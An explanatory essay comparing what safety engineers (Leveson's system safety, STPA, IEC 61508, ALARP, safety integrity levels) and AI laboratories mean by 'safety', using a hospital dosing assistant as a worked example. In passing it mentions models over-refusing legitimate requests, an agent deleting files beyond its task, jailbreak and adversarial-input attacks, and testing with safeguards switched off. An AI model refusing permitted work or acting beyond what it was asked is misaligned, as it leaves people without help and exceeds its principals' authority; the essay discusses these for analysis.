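# What "safety" means to safety engineers and to AI laboratories

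## What the two sides mean by safety, in brief

"Safety" has two established meanings in work on artificial intelligence (AI). Safety engineers, who work on systems such as railways, aircraft and power stations, call a system safe when using it under stated conditions carries no unacceptable risk of death, injury or damage. The companies that build large AI models mostly use the word for how a model behaves: whether it refuses dangerous requests, resists attempts to trick it, and does what its developers and users want. Some philosophers and policy researchers hold a third view, that safety should cover every harm AI causes. All three groups often use the word without saying which meaning they intend.

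In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's technical report for the launch, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI gives the share of attacks in which the model refused to help and explains that "higher values indicate better safety". It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks that sought help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", based on how it answers difficult and harmful requests.

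A railway engineer could accept all of those results and still not know whether Astra was safe. The engineer would first ask what system Astra was part of, what it did there and what losses could result. European railway law requires much the same questions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires a company that wants to make a significant change to the railway to begin by writing down what the system is for, which people and equipment belong to it, where its boundary lies, what surroundings it works in and what assumptions limit the assessment. The company then lists what could go wrong. The regulation defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and for some equipment it sets a numerical threshold. Where the failure of an electronic function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company need not reduce the failure rate further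 once it has demonstrated a rate of at most one failure in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running.

That number and Astra's 91.5% are both called measures of safety, but they measure different things, so comparing them does not show that railway signals are millions of times safer. The railway figure is a rate of failure per hour of service for a part whose job is known, while the refusal figure is a share of deliberate attacks on a program that might be used for almost any job. OpenAI cautions that its earlier models' scores on such prompts do not represent ordinary use.

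### The basic terms

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as death, injury, or damage to property, the environment or a mission. The death of a driver at a level crossing is a loss.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss when some condition in its surroundings is also present. Raised barriers are a hazard when a train is approaching, but whether anyone dies depends on whether a car is on the tracks. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) gives an AI example, the misclassification of a "slow down" traffic sign in fog. Definitions differ slightly. The European Commission's railway definition calls a hazard a condition. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, calls it an event or activity that could cause harm. Someone using the railway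 definition would list the raised barriers as the hazard, while someone using the report's might list a hacker's attack on the barrier software.

The two sides define risk in almost the same words, as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A fault that kills one person every ten years and a fault that kills ten people at once every hundred years both kill one person a decade on average, though many people would find the rarer disaster worse. Engineers can seldom bring a risk to zero, so under their definition of safety somebody always has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

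The model is the trained program. The system is the model with its software, users, operators, procedures and surroundings. GPT-6 Astra is a model, and a hospital desk where nurses consult it about incoming patients is a system. AI developers often define the system more narrowly: by "system-level safeguards" they usually mean software around the model, such as a filter that screens requests. Even including only that software can change the answer to a safety question, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a later OpenAI model before its release in November 2026, partly with requests for help in evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused when the surrounding filters were switched off, but every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated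 variant, which refused every request.

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and conduct match what its developers, users or society intend. If someone asks an AI agent to tidy one folder and it deletes files in another, its behaviour is misaligned. OpenAI treats alignment as part of safety. It reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety engineer would distinguish alignment from safety, because a braking controller can do exactly what its designers intended and still kill someone if they forgot about wet rails.

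Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, for instance by having it write software that locks a hospital's records for ransom. Habli explains that engineers traditionally treat unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. Bengio and colleagues include both under safety, which they define as an AI system's "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions".

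A model refuses when it declines to do what someone asks, as when a chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent. More refusals do not always make a better product, because a model can also refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found on one set of coding tests that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI also measures unnecessary refusals and says that Astra makes fewer.

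### Who the parties are

System safety researchers treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations. The best known is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose method starts with possible losses and traces them back to the hazards and decisions that could cause them. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, has applied this approach to AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) counts him among the researchers who want AI developers to keep applying the lessons of system safety while they build and deploy their systems.

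Assurance engineers produce and check the evidence that a system meets its safety requirements. Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This is the railway definition with a cause added. The word "use" is important because Habli means it to cover the algorithm in its setting, including the hardware, the doctors or drivers who rely on it, and even the staff shortages that led someone to install it. Heidy Khlaaf works at the AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) define safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or hazardous way, typically to protect human lives, the environment or even military assets.

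The AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use "safety" to cover more than refusals. OpenAI's overview of Astra also covers the model's hacking ability, its behavior while browsing the web, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Anthropic's standard safety evaluations include user wellbeing and bias.

Alignment researchers, who work in these companies, in universities and in non-profit groups, try to make a model's aims match human intentions. Many worry most about future systems that people could no longer control. Some avoid calling their work "safety" because they think the word suggests that a harmless but useless machine would count as success.

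Others want a wider definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the UK government for an "expansive" definition. Fearnley and Habli report that the institute's list of harms ranged from car crashes to the erosion of democratic institutions and poor labour practices among suppliers.

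These groupings are loose, and one person can belong to more than one. Habli, an engineer, thinks AI safety should consider social bias as well as physical accidents. Habli and McDermid (2024) have asked their own profession whether it can realistically address the moral, social and economic harms that AI brings. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure on system safety from governments and researchers who think its focus on physical harm is too narrow for AI.

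### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about AI safety tend to mix up what "safety" means, which harms deserve attention, and whether companies use the word honestly. A person can answer any one of these questions without answering the others.

People settle what "safety" means by looking at how engineers, standards bodies and developers use the word, or by arguing that one usage would serve everyone better. Two people could agree on every fact about GPT-6 Astra, including which requests it refuses, and still disagree about whether those facts concern its safety because they define the word differently.

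A definition of safety can't settle which harms deserve attention, because that depends on values and priorities. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, argues against stretching the word by asking readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm, taking on discrimination as well. But the agency's present remit doesn't imply that discrimination at work is unimportant, since a different agency deals with it. Bengio and colleagues similarly narrowed their own report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but they left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. They present the new edition as a complement to broader assessments, such as that of a United Nations panel, so its narrower scope doesn't mean that bias matters less.

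A company's honesty depends on what it knows, what it tells people and what it lets them go on believing. A company can be open about using an unusual definition of safety. OpenAI states in the Astra system card that it ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the safeguards that surround the released product. It also reports the unfavourable finding that Astra's reasoning is harder for people to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This openness does not make "safety" the right word for what OpenAI measured. A company could also copy the engineers' definition into its brochure and still mislead people about its evidence.

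Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of adopting safety engineers' terms and stripping them of their meaning. They take a position in each of the three disputes, arguing that developers' definitions depart from the engineering one, that safety must centre on human lives, the environment and critical assets, and that developers use the borrowed terms to suggest they comply with established standards when they do not. Each claim needs its own evidence. The documents plainly show that the definitions differ, but a reader could accept that and reject the other two claims.

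### What depends on the word

The difference in meaning matters more because buyers, regulators and military officers also act on the word "safety". On European railways, the word has legal consequences. An independent body assesses the company's work on risk and writes a report, after which the national safety authority may ask for further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Other assessors must also accept the report if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and equivalent criteria for acceptable risk apply. An official who sees that a signalling system has passed therefore knows what has been shown about it and for which conditions.

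A hospital manager who reads that a chatbot is "significantly safer" has learned how the model responded to a set of hard requests. This is useful if the manager worries about patients who write to the chatbot about self-harm. It does not show how often the chatbot, inside that hospital's software and on a busy night, would lead a nurse to a wrong decision. The manager cannot easily find this out. Habli points out that organisations that deploy a general-purpose model often lack the access to the model and its data that they would need to estimate the likelihood of harm.

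The definition affects how much a regulator is responsible for. An agency with a mandate for "AI safety" could investigate a discriminatory hiring program under the wide definition, but not under the engineers' traditional one. Fearnley and Habli add that the field's boundaries influence which risks get priority, where funding goes and whose expertise counts.

In defence, the person relying on the word "safety" may be approving a weapon or a system that helps choose targets. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that when developers use familiar terms like this one, an officer responsible for managing risk may assume the developer has met the military's standards and approve the system based on evidence about something else.

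## The safety engineers' view: no unacceptable loss from a defined system

Safety engineers begin by asking what people stand to lose. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper about hospitals, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders". The stakeholders are the people with something at risk, such as patients, pilots, owners and neighbours.

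Leveson counts much more than injury as a loss. Fearnley and Habli describe a narrower norm in safety science, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also lists a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information and unhappy customers. For a probe to an icy moon, Leveson's list of losses includes carrying microbes there from Earth, which a later mission might mistake for native life. An engineer who follows her can therefore treat a privacy breach as a safety matter, provided the stakeholders name it as a loss before the analysis starts. Every hazard and requirement the engineer then writes must trace back to a named loss. Leveson puts little weight on calculating the probability of a loss, although some industries and countries define safety by an acceptable level of risk.

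### Why safety belongs to the whole system

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 although, on Leveson's account, no part of it failed. Sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown to the software. They also normally produced false signals as the legs unfolded during the descent, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The programmers had instructions to treat a signal from the sensors as a landing, and they had set the software to start early to even out the load on the processor. The software therefore treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so testing either one alone would have shown nothing wrong.

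Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. She argues that such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, though accidents in which a part breaks still happen. Stronger legs or cleaner code would not have saved the lander. Engineers call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts of a system work together.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies the same reasoning to a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway. American accident investigators found that Tesla had not designed the car's control system to recognise a crossing lorry. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own guidance ruled out. Better vision might have prevented the crash, but so might a limit on where drivers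 could switch Autopilot on, which an engineer who examined only the vision software would have missed.

The system also includes the company. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, most press coverage concentrated on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber's risk assessment, supervision of drivers and safety culture.

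### Why a hazard is a state

Leveson counts a state as a hazard if it could lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, the designers can do something about it, and the system should never enter it. The designers of a chemical plant can control whether toxic gas leaves the plant but not the wind, so the release is the hazard and the wind is part of the surroundings. Any aircraft in flight could crash, but airlines have to fly, so flight itself is not a hazard. For air traffic control, the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

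Defining a hazard as a state rather than an event is partly a convention. In 2011 Leveson wrote that engineers could use either as long as they were consistent. She described the release of a gas as an event and gas in the air as a condition, and said the main difference is that the condition lasts. Leveson and Thomas later settled on states and conditions.

They are much stricter about keeping causes off the list of hazards. "Brake failure" is not a hazard in their method, because an engineer who lists it will look for faulty brakes and may never consider the driver who braked too late. A model's output is also a cause. An engineer who lists "the model proposes a wrong dose" as the hazard will miss the case where a correct dose reaches the wrong patient.

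### A hospital assistant that proposes drug doses

In *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering*, Leveson describes the discipline as managing hazards, from finding them to eliminating or controlling them. Her method for finding them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. The engineer names the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of controllers with their commands and feedback, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out why a controller might give them.

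Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads the patient's record and proposes a dose. The doctor accepts, changes or rejects the dose, a pharmacist checks the order and releases the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. One of the drugs is gentamicin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. If too much builds up in the body, it can damage hearing and the kidneys.

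The hospital might name two losses:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers injury.
- L-2: Confidential information about a patient leaks.

Three hazards could lead to them:

- H-1: A patient receives a drug or dose that does not suit their condition (L-1).
- H-2: A patient goes without a drug they need (L-1).
- H-3: People with no right to a patient's information have access to it (L-2).

Leveson warns that withholding medical treatment can be as dangerous as giving a risky treatment, which is why H-2 is included. An assistant that declined every question about gentamicin would never propose a bad dose, but it could leave a patient on a busy ward untreated.

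Next the engineer draws the control structure. Hospital managers decide which drugs the assistant may cover. The doctor orders a drug, the pharmacist releases or blocks it, and the nurse gives it. Feedback travels the other way, through blood results in the patient record, which the doctor, the pharmacist and the assistant all read. Dobbe uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to show what can happen without such feedback. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system they used to pick out suspects took no account of what a false accusation did to a family.

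The model's place in this structure depends on how the hospital sets up the software. Leveson and Thomas distinguish controlling something from influencing it. If the doctor has to enter each dose, the model only supplies information. If a proposal becomes an order unless the doctor objects, the model is a controller and the engineer has to analyse its commands too.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the doctor's order, they might produce this:

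| How the order can be unsafe | Example | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor does not give it | The assistant is down, and the doctor waits for a proposal while an infection spreads | Doctors must be able to order without the assistant |
| The doctor gives it | The doctor accepts a standard dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing | No patient may receive gentamicin without a recent kidney result |
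| The doctor gives it too early, too late or out of order | The doctor orders a second dose before the blood test on the first comes back | The pharmacist must see the blood level before releasing the next dose |
| It stops too soon or runs too long | A repeat order continues after the infection has cleared | Repeat orders must lapse unless a doctor renews them |

The last step is to explain how a competent doctor could accept the standard dose. Leveson and Thomas look for a mismatch between what a controller believes and what is true. In an example based on a spacecraft's thruster controller, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces an unsafe shutdown command to the computer's false belief that the craft is on the ground. In the hospital, the assistant might read a copy of the record made at midnight. At six in the morning, the laboratory reports that the patient's kidneys are getting worse.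 At eight, the assistant proposes a dose that would have been right at midnight. The doctor assumes that the assistant used the morning result, and the pharmacist assumes that the doctor has checked.

Every component in this example works as its makers specified, and testing the model's knowledge of drug doses would not reveal the problem. Preventing it requires constraints on several parts of the system. The assistant must show the time of every result it has used, and the pharmacist's screen must show the latest kidney result without relying on the assistant. The requirement on the model follows from the patient's kidney function and how the ward uses the model.

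Leveson says engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, make it rarer if they cannot, and limit the damage as a last resort. In her medical example, the connectors for oxygen and medication tubing have different shapes, so nobody can join the wrong ones. The hospital could bar the assistant from handling gentamicin, which would remove the assistant's contribution to H-1 for that drug. It could also add warnings, or rely on blood tests to catch a high level early. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that the most effective remedies usually do something other than add duplicate parts. A second model that checked the first would be little help here if it read the same midnight copy.

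Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and they give no figures in the handbook, so independent trials would carry more weight. Even Dobbe says it would be naive to expect these techniques to transfer easily to AI, because the control structure of a flexible AI system is hard to draw. STPA would be much harder to apply to a frontier model that has not yet been given a job than to a hospital assistant with only one. Dobbe also points out that whoever draws the diagram exercises power over the people in it, and that vulnerable people should therefore have a say in how it is drawn.

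### Reliable parts and safe systems

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. If the requirements are wrong, a part can meet them every time and still contribute to an accident. She gives the example of firing a gun in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

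Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. Operators sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring their written procedures, even though doing so makes them unreliable. Leveson says that following the instructions contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, published in February 2025, Dobbe (2025) argues that the first full International AI Safety Report, released a week earlier, confuses the two. The report, which had 96 contributors, defines safety largely by whether a system avoids harmful outputs. It defines a system as one or more models with components such as interfaces and filters, which leaves out the users. Dobbe objects that this definition hides remedies such as staff training, working rules and outright bans. In his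 view, filters and training on human feedback may make a model more reliable, but they are not enough on their own to support a claim of safety. He credits the report for recommending system safety methods but complains that its executive summary omits the recommendation.

Dobbe uses facial recognition to show that reliable parts do not guarantee safety. As it becomes more accurate, it becomes more useful to someone who wants to persecute a minority. This supports his point only if deliberate harm counts as a safety failure, and engineers disagree about whether it does. Leveson's 2011 definition covers unplanned events, so it would exclude persecution, and Habli says engineers have traditionally treated malicious harm as a security matter. But in the lecture slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson also counts intentional losses. Even on that wider definition,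 the example has little in common with the Mars lander, whose designers overlooked an interaction between two parts, because the persecutor's system does what its operator wants. AI laboratories also count such misuse under safety, so the example does little to distinguish Dobbe's meaning from theirs.

His example of a safe system with an unreliable part works better. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews receive live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so a wrong forecast usually causes financial loss rather than deaths. Forecasts are wrong often enough that nobody would want to fly relying on them alone, although a forecast of a 30% chance of storms has arguably not failed, in Leveson's strict sense, when a storm arrives.

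Dobbe goes too far, though, when he says that good design of the wider system may guarantee safety. The other safeguards still have to work when the unreliable part fails. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had equipment for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut power to that equipment.

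### The curse of flexibility

Engineers once had to build a machine to get an autopilot. Now an engineer describes how the autopilot should work, a programmer turns the description into instructions, and a general-purpose computer carries them out. Leveson argues that the physical limits of machines had a hidden benefit, because they kept designs simple enough for people to understand. Software is limited instead by how much complexity people can keep track of, and programmers can easily exceed that limit without noticing, a problem she calls the curse of flexibility.

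The division of labour causes trouble too, because the programmer may know little about autopilots and the expert may leave something out. Leveson traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the twenty years before her book to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous ones came mostly from gaps in the requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft. Two spacecraft are a small sample, but the finding fits the loss of the Mars lander. Leveson says the worst problems come when neither the programmer nor the expert knows how the program should behave or what it must avoid.

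Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Its developers cannot fully explain how their models work internally, and they train the models before anyone knows what products other companies will build with them. In 2022 he called large language models "unsafe by design". In the heading of his 2025 reply's conclusion, he called "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. In the text, he asks whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers more mildly, "In some ways, yes." For many safety-critical jobs, he recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

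He gives two arguments for this conclusion, and they prove different things. The first is that a claim about safety needs a context, which a general-purpose model lacks. If that is right, nobody can call the model either safe or unsafe. The second is that the models are too complex for anyone to rule out dangerous outputs. This is a reason to call a system unsafe if a dangerous output could lead to a loss in that system, as it could on a ward with no pharmacist.

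One objection is that if generality ruled out safety, the safety-critical systems that engineers already build with general-purpose parts would be unsafe too. Leveson's autopilot runs on a general-purpose computer, and many cars and medical devices run operating systems written by people who did not know which products would use them.

Engineers accept such parts only on certain conditions, which Leveson illustrates with an automatic door. The door must never close on anyone. In a building it should also open on request, in case there is a fire, but on a train it must stay shut between stations except in an emergency evacuation. The manufacturer cannot work out all these requirements from the door alone, so the engineers responsible for the train have to derive them from the train's hazards and pass them to the manufacturer. Leveson adds that a reused part's old safeguards may not control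 the hazards of the new system, so engineers have to analyse the combination again.

An operating system might be required to start an urgent task within a fixed time and to keep one program from overwriting another's memory. Engineers can write these requirements down precisely and test for them. The supplier states the conditions under which the operating system will meet them, and the maker of a car or medical device that uses it checks that the product satisfies those conditions. This is possible because an operating system has a fairly narrow job, even though it has many uses. Nobody can write an equally complete specification of the right answer to every question a doctor might ask a language model.

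The hospital can still specify the job it wants done and surround the model with parts that engineers understand. A simple program could block any gentamicin order above the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. It would not catch a dose that was too low, so H-2 would need a separate check. Dobbe allows for this approach, saying that people who cannot prevent unsafe outputs should either find ways to stop those outputs from causing harm later or reconsider using the model. The objection therefore refutes his slogan but not his demand for a defined system.

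### Disagreements within the field

Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel starts from successful work rather than from losses. He prefers making sure that as many things as possible go right, which he calls Safety-II, to making sure that as few as possible go wrong, which he calls Safety-I. He regards people's ability to adapt as a resource, and wants investigators to understand how work normally succeeds before they explain why it sometimes fails.

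In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replied that Hollnagel's Safety-I bore little or no resemblance to what safety engineers had done for at least 70 years. In her 2026 paper, she also argues that the phrase "go right" is too vague to use. Things are going right when patients enjoy their hospital meals, for example, or when a chemical plant meets its production quota, even if it releases more poison. These examples are a little unfair to Hollnagel, since a hospital that adopted his approach would presumably study treatment instead of meals. But somebody still has to decide which successes matter, and specifying which losses are unacceptable is one way to do it. Leveson also argues that accidents are too rare for people to learn safety from success alone, and that a long run without one makes them overconfident.

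Leveson and Hollnagel have more in common than her tone suggests, because she also wants systems that let people adapt to the unexpected. In the hospital, someone following Hollnagel might watch how pharmacists notice wrong doses on ordinary days and protect the time they need to do it. Leveson would start with a patient receiving the wrong dose and ask, among other things, what happens on a night when the pharmacist is away.

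Leveson also disagrees with High Reliability Organization theorists, who study organisations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, and recommend their habits to everyone else. She thinks they confuse reliability with safety. She says that organisations devoted to the theory have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, though two disasters are too few to show whether such organisations do worse than others.

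Leveson also has doubts about safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect supporting evidence and neglect to look for contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers try to prove that the system is unsafe.

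## How engineering standards define safety when a system contains machine learning

Leveson lets the stakeholders of each system decide which losses they will not accept. The committees that write engineering standards make some of those decisions in advance for whole industries. Guide 51, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out how other committees should write about safety. IEC 61508 covers electronic equipment that protects people from machinery and industrial plant. Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise even when every part works as designed.

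| Standard | Edition | What safety means | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Third, 2014 | Freedom from risk which is not tolerable | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment |
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Freedom from risk which is not tolerable | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Absence of unreasonable risk | Injury, or damage to people's health |
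| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is not good enough for its task | Injury, or damage to people's health |

Under Guide 51, tolerable risk depends on the current values of society. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) instead ties it to "the current state of the art". The two tests could give different results in an industry whose best products are still riskier than society accepts.

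The standards also cover fewer kinds of harm than Leveson does. In the hospital example, a leak of confidential records was one of the two losses, but it is not a harm under any of these four standards unless it leads to injury or damage.

The word "risk" has two official meanings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the safety engineers' meaning, used in Guide 51, with the one in ISO 31000, a standard for managing organisations. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which means that risk can include opportunities. A company's risk manager and its safety engineer can therefore misunderstand each other even when both quote ISO correctly.

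The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 illustrates the purpose of ISO 21448. An engineer working only to ISO 26262 would look for malfunctions, such as a camera that loses power, and could overlook a control system that was not designed to recognise a crossing lorry. Machine learning makes this kind of hazard more common, because a model can misread a scene even when its hardware and code are not broken.

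### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the operator of a dangerous plant must keep its risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator has to take a further precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. Over 30 years, an average of 0.3 people would die. A device that halved the risk would prevent 0.15 deaths, which is worth £300,000 if an analyst values preventing one death at £2 million. The operator would have to buy the device if it cost £200,000, and probably if it cost £500,000, which is more than the benefit but not grossly more. The operator could refuse to buy it if it cost £30 million.

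British regulators also set upper and lower risk limits for this calculation. For people living near a nuclear site, the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk of death from accidents above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The legal duty continues below 1 in a million, but inspectors do not normally press for further reductions. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed the same upper limit for nuclear power. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he chose it because he thought people already accepted about that much risk in everyday life.

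These figures are one person's chance of dying in one year, not the chance of an accident. If an accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and would kill one neighbour in a hundred, the average neighbour's risk would be 1 in a million.

ALARP is one of several ways to decide how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC list it beside others such as the French rule GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The American military has its own scheme in MIL-STD-882E, and AI laboratories mostly set their limits by what a model can do.

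### Safety integrity levels

Once people have agreed on a tolerable level of risk, engineers have to reduce the risk to that level. Functional safety concerns the protective devices they add to control hazards they cannot design out. Under IEC 61508, each protective function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or all the time |
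|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The European railway threshold of one failure in a billion hours is at the strict end of SIL 4.

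Suppose a chemical reactor overheats about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A machine learning model that reads the sensors has to recognise this and cut off the feed, or the reactor will burst. The company and its regulator are willing to tolerate 0.00005 bursts a year, or one in 20,000 years. The largest share of demands on which the protective function may fail is then

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

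That is in the SIL 3 range, and the function has to make bursts 2,000 times rarer than they would be without it.

To find out whether the model is good enough, engineers could simulate n overheatings and count how many it misses. If it fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n tests with no misses, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than about 3/n of demands. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.0005 takes about 6,000 tests with no misses, or about 9,500 with one miss. They cannot wait for real overheatings, because one reactor would take 60,000 years to produce 6,000 of them.

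Running without failures would not be enough for equipment to meet SIL 3. IEC 61508 also has requirements for how people specify, design and maintain the equipment, because tests based on a specification may not reveal a mistake in it.

The simulated overheatings must also resemble the real ones. ISO/IEC call this a key assumption behind any statistical claim about a model's errors. They also suggest including rare but severe events more often than they really occur, so that testers see enough of them. Testers must then adjust for the altered mix before calculating a real failure rate.

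### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Suppose the reactor model fails on one pattern of sensor readings that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 overheatings. That failure rate is a fifth of the target, and the model has a 55% chance of passing all 6,000 tests. By chance, the plant would meet the pattern about once in 100,000 years. But a saboteur who discovered the pattern and could tamper with the sensors could produce it at any time, and the protection would fail every time. The 6,000 tests provide almost no evidence about that risk, because they measured how common the pattern is, not how hard it is to find. The demand rate of 0.1 a year also no longer applies, since the saboteur decides when to attack.

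An attacker who can keep trying may not need to understand the model. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

ISO/IEC describe how attackers can change a model's output by altering an image in ways people would not notice, or by putting stickers on real objects. An attack that works on one model often works on others, so attackers can practise on a public model. Ordinary security standards deal with attacks that corrupt the software, but ISO/IEC warn that existing practice is not sufficient when the software runs correctly but the model gives the wrong answer.

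One recommendation is to analyse who might attack the system and who would be harmed. If the only possible victims are the attackers, engineers can sometimes leave out the protection. That exception would rarely apply to misuse of AI models, because the victims are usually other people.

### Why a SIL is not an accuracy score

A SIL rates how reliably a protective function works when it is needed, while a model's accuracy is usually the share of test cases it gets right. Suppose the reactor's sensors take a reading every minute. In ten years that makes about 5.3 million readings, of which perhaps ten come from an overheating. A program that always reported "normal" would be right on 99.9998% of readings but would miss every overheating. A model that gave a false alarm on 5% of readings but never missed an overheating would be only 95% accurate, yet it could meet the SIL 3 failure target,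 though its operators might soon switch it off. ISO/IEC likewise say that better accuracy suggests better quality but is generally not enough to ensure safety.

Nobody can work out a SIL from GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, because the jailbreaks were not a random sample of the dangerous requests Astra receives in service. It would be easy to make the same mistake here, since the remaining 8.5% is numerically within the SIL 1 range.

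### What the standards for machine learning add

When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, the mature functional safety standards had no provisions for AI, and some banned it. Engineers normally write down what a protective function must do and check the software against that. ISO/IEC explain that in machine learning, the training data take the place of the specification. Engineers often cannot find the part of a model that guards against a particular hazard, and training examples they add to reduce one risk may affect how the model handles another.

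IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the procedures or something similar. Many errors of trained models are systematic, because the same input often produces the same error until somebody changes the model. They look random because nobody can predict which inputs will cause them.

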